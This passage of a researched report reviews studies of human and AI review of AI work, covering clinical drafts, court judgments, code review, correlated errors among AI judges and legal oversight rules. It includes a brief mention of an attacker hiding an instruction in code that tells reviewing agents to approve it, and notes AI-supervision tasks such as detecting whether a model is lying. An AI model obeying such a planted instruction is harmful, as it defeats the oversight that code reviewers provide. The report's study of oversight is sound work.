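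One experiment found no evidence that working first helps people keep their skills, which might have been a reason to do it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) reports on 552 American adults who practised judging health claims. Some saw the AI's verdict before judging, some saw it afterwards, and some practised without AI. About eight days later, 474 of them judged 16 new claims without an AI verdict. Those who had judged first did no better than those who had seen the verdict first, and may have done slightly worse. The AI was always right during practice, so the experiment couldn't show whether judging first helps people catch its errors.

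### Clinicians who go first

Experts might be more likely than people recruited online to stick to their own answers. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked each of 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's opinion from the start, and eight gave a provisional answer before seeing it.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 American doctors worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. The doctors had to list possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, choose a final diagnosis and propose next steps. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, and the AI then compared their analysis with its own.

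| | AI first | Clinician first |
|---|---|---|
| Veterinary radiologists' accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Veterinary radiologists' accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
| Doctors' score on written cases | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per written case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

The radiologists' accuracy figures cover only findings on which experts usually agree. They fit the pattern that anchoring would produce, but with so few radiologists the differences could be chance. Better evidence comes from the red flag that appeared beside a finding once the AI's confidence reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI first reported 20% of the findings just below that threshold and 48% of those just above it, compared with 25% and 40% for those who answered first. The bigger jump in the AI-first group suggests that the flag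 itself swayed them. The effect was small for findings that need urgent treatment, perhaps because the radiologists looked harder at those.

Answering first created a different problem, because people can evidently anchor on their own first answers too. The eight radiologists made 10,560 provisional judgements and changed only 70 after seeing the AI's, although the AI was more accurate than they were. When they and the AI disagreed, they revised their judgement about 5% of the time. They also found the AI less useful than the other group did.

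The doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues were more willing to change their minds. The clinician-first group scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. On the final diagnosis and next steps, their scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The overall three-point difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but the AI-first group's 8.9-point lead on the final diagnosis and next steps is less likely to be. More than nine in ten doctors in each group said they would use the tool in their daily work.

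The trial gives no separate scores for cases in which the AI was wrong, which is where answering first is supposed to help. It is also unclear how much time answering first adds. The 57-second difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds when the researchers left out six doctors who hadn't followed the procedure. At 20 cases a day, 92 seconds each would add about half an hour.

The study also found that the AI, unexpectedly, often repeated the doctor's diagnoses, which left it little value as a second opinion. The researchers had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but it received the case and the answer together. In a sample of cases, its list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it hadn't. Software could avoid this by withholding the doctor's answer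 until the model has produced its own.

### Is correcting a draft quicker than writing?

Working first on a diagnosis means writing down a few lines, but working first on a letter could mean writing the whole letter. The machine's draft would then no longer save time, although it may not save time anyway, because correcting a draft isn't necessarily quicker than writing one.

Doctors may spend more time editing AI-drafted replies to patients than they would need to write their own, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*. The research used 146,000 conversations from a hospital system's patient portal. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) report in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* that about 144,000 of these were used to train models. The three test sets contained 700 messages in all.

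The researchers in this study used software to compare each AI draft with a reply that a clinician had written without seeing it, and to count what a clinician would have to add and delete to turn the draft into that reply. On one test set, the draft from the best commercial model covered 43% of the clinician's reply, but only 20% of the draft matched anything the clinician had written. The researchers combined these figures into a score of 26%, which they interpret as 26% less editing, although nobody in the study edited a draft or measured how long editing takes.

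They also tried using one clinician's reply as the draft for another, and this scored only 24%. A low score therefore doesn't mean a draft is bad, because two competent clinicians will write different replies to the same patient. A doctor who gets a good reply that differs from the one she had in mind will probably just send it. That makes editing faster than the score implies, but she may also accept a reply worse than her own.

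Dartmouth gives an example of a question that an AI's draft can leave out. A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI's draft said the medication might require some changes to her diet, while the doctor asked whether she could be pregnant. A doctor who thinks about the nausea before opening the draft has a better chance of noticing the missing question about pregnancy. In tests by Seegmiller and colleagues, clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while small models without special instructions did so in 2%.

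The claim about time is the researchers' judgement. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, says a doctor who has to change 75% of a message may be better off starting from scratch, and guesses that drafts will bring substantial benefits once doctors change less than 30%. He also says colleagues report saving about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. The team plans to measure editing time in future work.

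In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) used computer logs to time 919 replies by 100 clinicians at the hospital in Groningen. The clinicians could start from an AI draft or an empty page.

| How the clinician replied | Median total time |
|---|---|
| Started from an empty page | 157 seconds |
| Started from the draft and kept at least a tenth of it | 153 seconds |
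| Started from the draft and discarded nearly all of it | 171 seconds |

Compared with clinicians who started from an empty page, those who used the draft spent 14 seconds less writing but 19 seconds more before they began. Their replies were also longer, 54 words compared with 34. The clinicians chose how to reply, so the messages may have differed between the groups. The drafts came from GPT-4 in 2024. Other hospitals had similar results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies in which access to drafts increased reading time and left reply time unchanged. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, found inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

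Writing first therefore takes little extra time for short messages, because the machine's draft wasn't saving much. It would take more for discharge letters, if the 54% saving in the Cardiff trial is typical.

### What a signature promises

Some people object to AI drafts even when the drafts save time and contain no errors. They argue that writing is how a person works out what she thinks. A writer who can't find a sentence to connect two points may realise that the points don't belong together. A model with the same outline will write a smooth transition, and nobody will discover the problem.

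Vague wording can hide a similar gap. Suppose a draft letter says the man's "kidney function should be monitored". A doctor can approve this because it's true. If she had written the sentence herself, she would probably have asked who should do the test, and when. Critics of AI writing think it is full of such phrases, which are vague enough to be true but sound like decisions.

Readers also treat a signed text as testimony. When the family doctor reads that the ward stopped ramipril because of the patient's kidneys, he takes this as the word of a colleague who knows the case. He can ring her with questions, and her reputation suffers if she was wrong. If she only approved a sentence that a model wrote, she may not be able to answer him. He also has less independent evidence than he thinks if two specialists sign letters that the same model drafted from the same notes, because their agreement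 doesn't mean that each reached the conclusion separately.

The best reply is that testimony depends on what the signer knows and is willing to defend, not on who chose the words. A person can spend an hour developing an argument with a model, reject most of its suggestions, check every claim and rewrite whatever she doesn't mean. She can then answer questions about the text as well as if she had typed it alone. Without a model, someone with a full-time job or an expert who struggles to write in English might publish nothing, and readers would lose those ideas. Readers who mark a text down only because it sounds like AI are judging how it was made instead of whether it is right.

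This is a convincing defence of people who really work that way, but readers can't tell them apart from people who pasted in the first answer. Careful prose used to be some evidence that the writer had taken trouble, but that evidence is now much weaker. Biro's experiment showed that edits don't prove close attention either.

One online discussion forum asked established members who used AI to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, to include nothing they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and to vouch for all of it. By that standard, a 400-word discharge letter would need at least eight minutes, close to the ten that the London doctors took to evaluate theirs. Forty such letters would take more than five hours, so a doctor who signs that many in an afternoon isn't meeting the standard.

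The order of work matters here too, because the defence is strongest for people who use AI after they have worked out what they want to say. Someone who writes her argument in Portuguese and has a model translate it has already made the decisions, and someone who gives the model detailed notes has made most of them. Someone who asks for a draft and then looks for things to change may never make those decisions.

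### Where working first is affordable

Answer-first review takes little extra time when the judgement is short, even if the work behind it is long. A teacher can write down a mark before seeing the AI's, and a radiologist can record what she sees. A doctor can't write a whole discharge letter first without losing most of the benefit of the draft, but she could take a minute to list what the letter must contain. For the man with pneumonia, she might write "ramipril stopped, kidney test in a week, X-ray in six weeks". Comparing the draft with her list might then reveal missing content, which reviewers find hard to notice. None of these experiments tested such a list, and it won't help with anything she forgets.

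Working first can also make the result worse if the machine is usually right. For the veterinary radiologists, answering first raised accuracy by four percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by two when the AI was right. If those figures are taken at face value, answering first improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than two thirds of the time. The AI was right on 94% of all findings, and at that rate answering first would gain about 0.2 points and lose about 1.9. To offset that loss, an error accepted from the AI would have to do about eight times as much harm as an error made by overruling it.

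Some errors do far more harm than others. If a doctor overrules a sound draft and orders an unnecessary blood test, the patient loses a morning, but if she accepts a draft that omits a necessary one, his kidneys may fail. She may also know things the model doesn't, such as what his daughter said on the phone. It makes sense for her to write those down before she opens the draft, however good the model is.

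## Can explanations or other AI systems help the reviewer?

A doctor who has made her own list still has to check the rest of the draft against the notes, and software might make that easier. It could explain how the AI reached its answer, show her the passages behind each statement, or have a second AI system look for mistakes. Researchers judge such help partly by its effect on *over-reliance*, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong.

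### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Many early experiments found that explanations left over-reliance unchanged or made it worse. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that checking the explanations in those experiments had taken about as much effort as doing the task. They ran five studies in which 731 people had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and its accuracy was usually 80%. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

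The highlighted route reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes, grids of 50 by 50 squares, but made no difference on small and medium ones. Solving a maze that large takes a long time, but checking the route only requires following the line to see whether it hits a wall. The benefit was larger when the explanation was easier to follow, and people also over-relied less when a right answer paid more. This fits the model of Huang and colleagues, in which people check when checking is worth the effort.

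Mazes were a favorable test of explanations, though, because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. A language model can give a fluent, consistent explanation for a wrong answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with an AI's answer to each. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

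| What came with the AI's answer | People who agreed when it was right | People who agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

(People agreed with so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people agree with an answer more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link.

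Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions made people less likely to accept a wrong answer, but most people still missed or ignored them.

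Explanations worked better on questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw the AI's explanation recovered from 47.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only the answer. They also agreed with more of its right answers. One likely reason is that readers can check an LSAT argument using only the question, while they usually need outside information to check a factual claim.

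### Radiologists and the AI's reasoning

The format of an explanation also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 101 American radiologists into four groups and gave each radiologist 20 cases. One group worked without AI. A second saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a third saw its five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each, and a fourth saw its step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis.

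Radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without AI. Seeing the diagnosis alone added 5.0 points and seeing the list added 2.5, but either of those smaller gains could be due to chance.

The list did the most harm when GPT-4 was wrong. Radiologists followed a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop looking for a sixth possibility. A discharge letter with every section filled in may have the same effect.

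They also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors notice an AI's errors. Their data support this relative to the list, but not relative to the diagnosis alone. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed 30% of wrong diagnoses, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw little or no explanation.

Some of the advantage may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave only a diagnosis, and 65% with the first choice on its list. The reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted statistically for this difference. But when they kept only the cases in which all the formats were equally right or wrong, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning. GPT-4 on its own outperformed every group of radiologists.

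### How an average can hide lost corrections

Help from an AI can make people much worse at correcting it, even when their average accuracy barely changes. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items related to supervising AI systems. The raters decided, for example, whether an AI agent's plan was safe or a model was lying. The researchers chose tasks that both people and models often get wrong. For each item, they used the most common answer from a panel of about three people.

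The researchers tested two kinds of assistance. In *Top-N*, Anthropic's model Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with a short reason for each, in random order and without confidence scores. The researchers hoped people would recognise the right answer when Sonnet's top answer was wrong. In *iterative subtask delegation*, Google's Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers in which it had high confidence and left the rest to the person. It then split unresolved questions further or combined the answers into a final one for the person to review. This method was intended to focus people's effort on the parts where Gemini had low confidence.

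The assistance seems to have had little effect on the panels' overall accuracy, which was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Top-N and 64.5% with subtasks. But on the items that Sonnet got wrong when it worked alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Top-N. On the items that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with subtasks.

The averages don't show this because people improved on the items that the models got right. For Top-N, the percentages work out as follows for every 1,000 items.

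| | Right answers where Sonnet was right (653 items) | Right answers where Sonnet was wrong (347 items) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| People with Top-N | 546 | 71 | 617 |

People gained 48 right answers and lost 56. The 48 gained don't help an organisation that already has Sonnet's answers and wants people to correct them, because Sonnet had those right. The 56 lost are nearly half of the corrections people would otherwise have made.

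On a set of questions about lying, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but one of its alternatives was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. When questions were split into subtasks, the model often left people little to do. On questions about cultural knowledge, it answered 96% of the subtasks and left none unanswered in 86.5% of sessions, so people who were meant to supply what the model lacked mostly reviewed its work.

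Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons don't establish what the assistance caused. They ran each condition as a separate study, with different people for each set of questions, and they can't show that they assigned people at random. Only 11 people judged the agents' plans without help, so a few unusually good raters could have changed that group's result. The assistants also couldn't search the web, although the models that served as the standard could search it on two of the eight sets.

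An earlier test of similar methods, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), found a milder version of the pattern. On questions where the AI had low confidence, seeing its two best answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, people's accuracy showed no clear gain and no loss.

### Law students with a citing assistant

Assistance worked much better in an experiment on court cases. When a company sues someone over a debt and gets no response, an American court can issue a *default judgment* in the company's favour. Only 6% of defendants in debt collection cases at the main court in Los Angeles respond, so defendants rarely challenge the company's documents. Court attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human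 Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 of the court's default judgments. They found defects that should have prevented a judgment in 4% of the cases, and inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount in 10%.

One assistant answers reviewers' narrow questions, such as whether a complaint gives the date of the last payment. A language model first picks out relevant quotations and tables from company documents. Ordinary software then looks for each one in the originals and discards any it can't find. The model writes a recommendation only after this check, with links to the passages. The assistant helps the reviewer by constraining generation to keep out invented quotations.

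The researchers trained 66 law students and randomly gave some of them the assistant. The assistant raised average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut reviewing time by about a quarter. Students who had it made 62% fewer errors on one requirement, proof of the balance owed when the original lender wrote off the debt. The time savings were clear for five of the seven requirements and ranged from 24% to 34%.

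The 62% doesn't mean the students caught many more defects. The rates Worledge and colleagues report for this requirement imply the following numbers.

| Out of 204 reviews in each group | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defects missed (of 14) | 3 | 2 |
| Sound documents wrongly rejected (of 190) | 26 | 9 |
| Total errors | 29 | 11 |

The assistant mostly reduced false alarms, probably because it showed students where the proof was when they couldn't find it themselves. This is useful because false alarms are what make review harmful when most of the work is sound. But it helps companies with good paperwork more than debtors, who need the court to catch defects. On another requirement, the catch rate rose from 61% to 94%, though Worledge and colleagues say this reflects only one or two cases.

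### Why did the court assistant do better?

The assistants' accuracy explains part of the difference from Shi and colleagues' results. The court assistant was right 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the requirement, whereas Sonnet was right on 65% of items. On the written-off balance, students who used the assistant were right 95% of the time, and a student who copied all its answers would have been right 94% of the time. Students caught most of its mistakes, but also accepted some in cases that students working alone got right.

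The questions were also narrower. A reader can check the date of the last payment by looking in a document, but no single line of text can settle whether a model is lying. The court assistant cited evidence that students could open, while Sonnet gave only its reasons.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a 2025 study at Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested how evidence affects people's judgments when the AI is unreliable. Participants judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The researchers focused on 280 sentences about which an AI fact-checker was unsure. The fact-checker was right only about 60% of the time on these sentences. Different groups of participants saw different parts of its output.

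When the AI fact-checker was right, people who saw only its search results and selected quotations were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, against 61.5% without help, which is no real difference. People who also saw its reasoning and verdict did even better when it was right (86%), but significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong. Evidence can therefore help even if the AI's conclusions are poor, as long as the software doesn't push people towards those conclusions.

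For a discharge letter, this suggests showing the line from the drug chart beside the dose of amoxicillin, without a green tick marking the dose as correct. But the benefit may not last. After the raters in Jain's experiments had more practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75% to 83%. The quotations then no longer helped with the difficult sentences, and the full output, which included the AI's verdict and confidence, made the raters less accurate.

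Reviewers might learn on their own when to distrust an assistant, but only if they find out when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five questions with a chatbot that argued for an answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust consistently wrong chatbots much less than consistently right ones. Without this feedback, the wrong chatbots persuaded participants 48% of the time and the right ones 38%. A doctor who approves letters rarely finds out which ones contained errors.

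### AI systems that look for errors

Christiano expected AI systems to help reviewers by finding flaws, since a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, training models to criticise code. The models caught more bugs than people paid to review the same kind of code, and raters preferred the models' comments to human ones in 63% of cases. The models also found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated "flawless".

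However, the critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. Teams of a person and a critic caught about as many real bugs as critics alone and reported fewer false ones. People were therefore useful for rejecting false alarms, as we would expect from Christiano's argument, but they found few additional real bugs.

A critic also needs the sources to check the draft against. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes an AI judge that was given only an answer and found nothing wrong with it in three separate attempts. The error was visible only by comparing the answer with a passage the judge hadn't received. Without the drug chart, neither an AI nor a doctor can tell whether the dose in the letter for the man with pneumonia is right.

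Even with the right material, a second model may make the same mistakes as the first. Researchers measure this overlap with a correlation, which is 0 if the two models' errors are unrelated and 1 if both are wrong on exactly the same items. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors, and 0.41 between people's errors and a model's.

Suppose that two reviewers are each wrong on 35% of items. If their errors were independent, the second would be wrong on 35% of the items that the first got wrong. At a correlation of 0.41, the figure for a model and people working alone, that share rises to about 62%, so people would catch about 38% of the model's errors. At 0.60, the figure for two models, it rises to about 74%, so a second model would catch only about 26%. People using Top-N were right on 20.6% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, so with the model's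 help they may have become no better at correcting it than another model.

Better models don't necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), three leading models from different companies were 91% to 93% accurate as judges, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding judges therefore helps less than it seems to, as the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) suggests.

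*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of AI judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors. Similar training data could explain some of this overlap, as could unclear marking instructions or disagreement among the human raters.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that if a hospital uses the same family of models to write and check medical letters, the checker may give high scores to letters with errors that neither model can recognise.

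### Should people stop reviewing code?

In *The End of Code Review*, software researcher Martin Monperrus (2026) argues that AI should take over most review. He considers it unworkable for people to review all the code AI writes, because they can't keep up with the volume and so approve code that looks right and passes its tests. He cites earlier research at Microsoft suggesting that human reviewers rarely found deep logical errors even before AI. AI agents, he argues, can read the whole program, run the tests and fix what they find, at any hour.

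In a shorter essay, Monperrus turns this into a rule, "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker", and extends it to scientific papers. He would keep human review for high-risk changes, new designs and code for which the law requires a named person to be accountable. For most other changes, an agent's approval would be enough, and people would step in only if the agent was unsure.

People do struggle to keep up, as they did at the company He and colleagues studied. But some of Monperrus's evidence is about agents that solve programming problems, and an agent that writes code well may still miss errors in code that looks finished.

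Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, want agents to do much of the work but people to keep the main decisions, so that a team still understands its software and someone is accountable for it. They also cite research in which reviewers with AI help reported a larger number of minor problems, but not of serious ones. Monperrus replies that teams can spread knowledge in other ways, such as pair programming, and that ethical questions belong in planning and in monitoring after release.

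A stronger reply is that a reviewing model may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code, as Monperrus accepts. He proposes requiring several independent agents to agree before a change goes through, and using specialised models for security. But the correlations suggest that agents from different companies are less independent than his proposal requires. An attacker could also hide an instruction in the code telling the reviewing agents to approve it. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has fully solved this problem and that human reviewers don't have it.

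His plan also relies on agents to flag when they need a person. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of ways to decide, mostly from the model's confidence, whether to use its answer or a person's. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination afterwards, the results were on average 0.3 points worse than always using whichever of the two was more accurate. Jain and colleagues had more success with fact-checking. Sending low-confidence cases to people raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, and giving those people evidence raised it to 91.3%. Their fact-checker's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, but an agent that is confident and wrong won't send its work to a person.

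This is a good reason to keep some human judgement, but it doesn't justify the kind of review that Monperrus criticises. The people who corrected over a third of Sonnet's errors had answered the questions themselves without seeing its answers, unlike a programmer who glances at a finished change and approves it. Answer-first review might provide some of the same independence, as might checks that don't depend on a language model's judgement, such as type systems and proof checkers. For a discharge letter, the doctor can also draw on what they saw and heard on the ward, whereas a second model that reads the same notes will lack the same facts as the first.

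## What should laws and organisations ask of a reviewer?

If people are to keep a role in checking AI's work, somebody has to decide what that role involves. Lawmakers have mostly required that a person be able to step in, but have set hardly any rules on how much time the reviewer needs or how many errors she has to catch.

### What the main rules require

The EU AI Act's *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires companies that build "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. High-risk systems include some medical devices and systems that screen job applicants, but a tool that only drafts discharge letters may not count.

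Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since the experts in the EduPanel experiment knew that the AI could be wrong and still missed more than half of the planted errors. The article requires a specific check only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities.

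The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

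One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The law presumes that a company complies if it follows an official standard. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and have so far published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a general right not to be subject to a decision, such as a loan refusal, that a computer makes alone and that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented.

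Because Article 22 covers only decisions that a computer makes alone, an organisation could try to avoid it by having an employee click "approve". Regulators therefore ask whether the human involvement was meaningful. European regulators agreed in 2018 that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Dutch guidance from 2025 requires reviewers to consider relevant factors that the algorithm didn't use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

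The UK has its own version of the GDPR. Draft guidance from the ICO, the British privacy regulator, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. Many employers seem to fall short of this. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers and found that they often relied on recruitment tools without effective oversight.

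In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically. Uber has appealed. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and that the regulator said a human should have reviewed these decisions first. Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) points out that there was no human review at all, so the case doesn't show how much would have been enough. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal came closer to that question in 2023, when it found that human involvement in several of Uber's deactivations had been little more than symbolic.

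Professional rules make the person who signs a document responsible for checking it. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, to the best of her knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. The rule long predates ChatGPT, but judges have used it against lawyers whose filings cited invented cases. In 2024 the American Bar Association said that how much a lawyer must independently check depends on the AI tool and the task.

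None of these rules lists all the evidence that would prove a review took place, so the second column of this table is partly inference.

| Rule | What would probably count as proof | What that proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Design documents, training records, logs and a working override | Whether the overseers notice errors |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A record that someone with authority considered the case before the decision took effect | Whether that person would have noticed a wrong recommendation |
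| US Rule 11 | The signature, and an account of the inquiry if somebody challenges the filing | Errors that nobody challenges |

An organisation could satisfy all three without measuring what share of errors its reviewers catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes regulators' choice between checklists, which take little effort but may pass oversight that doesn't work, and experiments with real overseers, which take far more.

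### Do such rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms. An agency that would otherwise have to defend the algorithm can point to the person who checks it. Johannes Walter, an economic researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, makes a similar complaint: "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

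Green wants to move the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* also recommends this approval step for the AI Act.

The evidence on reviewers supports Green's demand for proof that review works more than it supports rejecting review altogether. The transcriptionists who corrected dictated notes would easily have passed a test of whether they catch errors, and Biro's doctors would have failed it. If doctors fail, a hospital still has to compare the AI drafts they review with the letters they write themselves, which also contain errors, before deciding whether to use the system.

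Other critics worry about the reviewer. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* to describe how the human operator nearest to an accident takes the blame, despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

This is close to the double bind that David Woods described in 1985, when companies were starting to use computer systems that gave expert advice. The person remains responsible but has neither the time nor the information to reach a different decision from the system's. Feigh concludes that if workers remain accountable for AI-assisted work, their employers must give them the time, training and authority to verify it.

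A doctor who signs forty letters in an afternoon can formally reject any of them. But the hospital chose the software that drafts them, the number of letters and the time she has to check them, and each rejection makes her later for her patients. If she misses a wrong dose, the letter still goes out with her signature.

### Why somebody should still answer

A named reviewer is worth having even if she catches few errors, because somebody has to deal with the ones that get through. If the family doctor notices that the letter for the man with pneumonia doesn't say when to test his kidneys, the doctor needs somebody at the hospital who will take his call, find out what the ward intended and correct the letter. If the omission has already harmed the patient, somebody has to explain it to him and try to put it right. A hospital where nobody has to explain errors also has less reason to prevent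 them.

But the person who explains and repairs an error need not be the one who takes the blame. If hardly anyone would have caught the error in three minutes, the doctor can still explain and repair it, while the manager who allowed only three minutes is held responsible for that limit. A fair test would be whether a careful colleague with the same time, information and software would have caught the error. The hospital could measure this by planting errors and counting how many colleagues catch them. If most colleagues miss errors of that kind, the hospital should change the workload or the tool, because replacing or retraining one doctor won't help much.

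This defence of accountability doesn't address Green's argument, though. A hospital can name a doctor who is accountable for its letters without claiming that she has checked each one. If it claims she has, it needs evidence about the checking.

### Designs that researchers have tested

*Supporting evidence with each claim* has done fairly well in experiments. Law students reviewed debt cases faster and made fewer errors when they had linked passages from the documents, and quotations helped people check Gemini's sentences. A hospital's contract with its software company could require every dose, date and test result to come with the line it was taken from, and let doctors send back any that didn't. This would probably save time and prevent false alarms, but it wouldn't reveal missing content.

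*Sending only uncertain items to people* has had mixed results. It improved accuracy in the fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind, but not in the much larger set of comparisons by Shi and colleagues. It would also raise the share of faulty drafts among those the reviewer reads. Suppose 10 of 100 drafts are faulty and the software flags 20 drafts, including 6 of the faulty ones. Then 30% of the drafts the doctor reads are faulty instead of 10%, so the rarity of errors is less likely to make her miss them. The other four faulty drafts go out without human review, and the hospital can estimate how many such drafts there are only if somebody also checks some of the unflagged ones.

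*Full checks of a random sample* are a proven way to measure errors. Researchers used them to find the defects in Los Angeles default judgments and in the dictated notes. But small samples give only a rough estimate. If a doctor fully checks 20 random letters and finds nothing wrong, up to 14% of all letters could still be faulty, because at that rate about one sample of 20 in every twenty would contain no faulty letters. She would need to check about 300 letters and find nothing wrong to lower that limit to 1%. Both figures assume that a full check finds every error.

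Sampling protects later patients only if the hospital acts on the results. The studies of judgments and dictated notes measured errors at one point in time, so they can't show whether regular sampling would have reduced those errors.

### Designs that are still proposals

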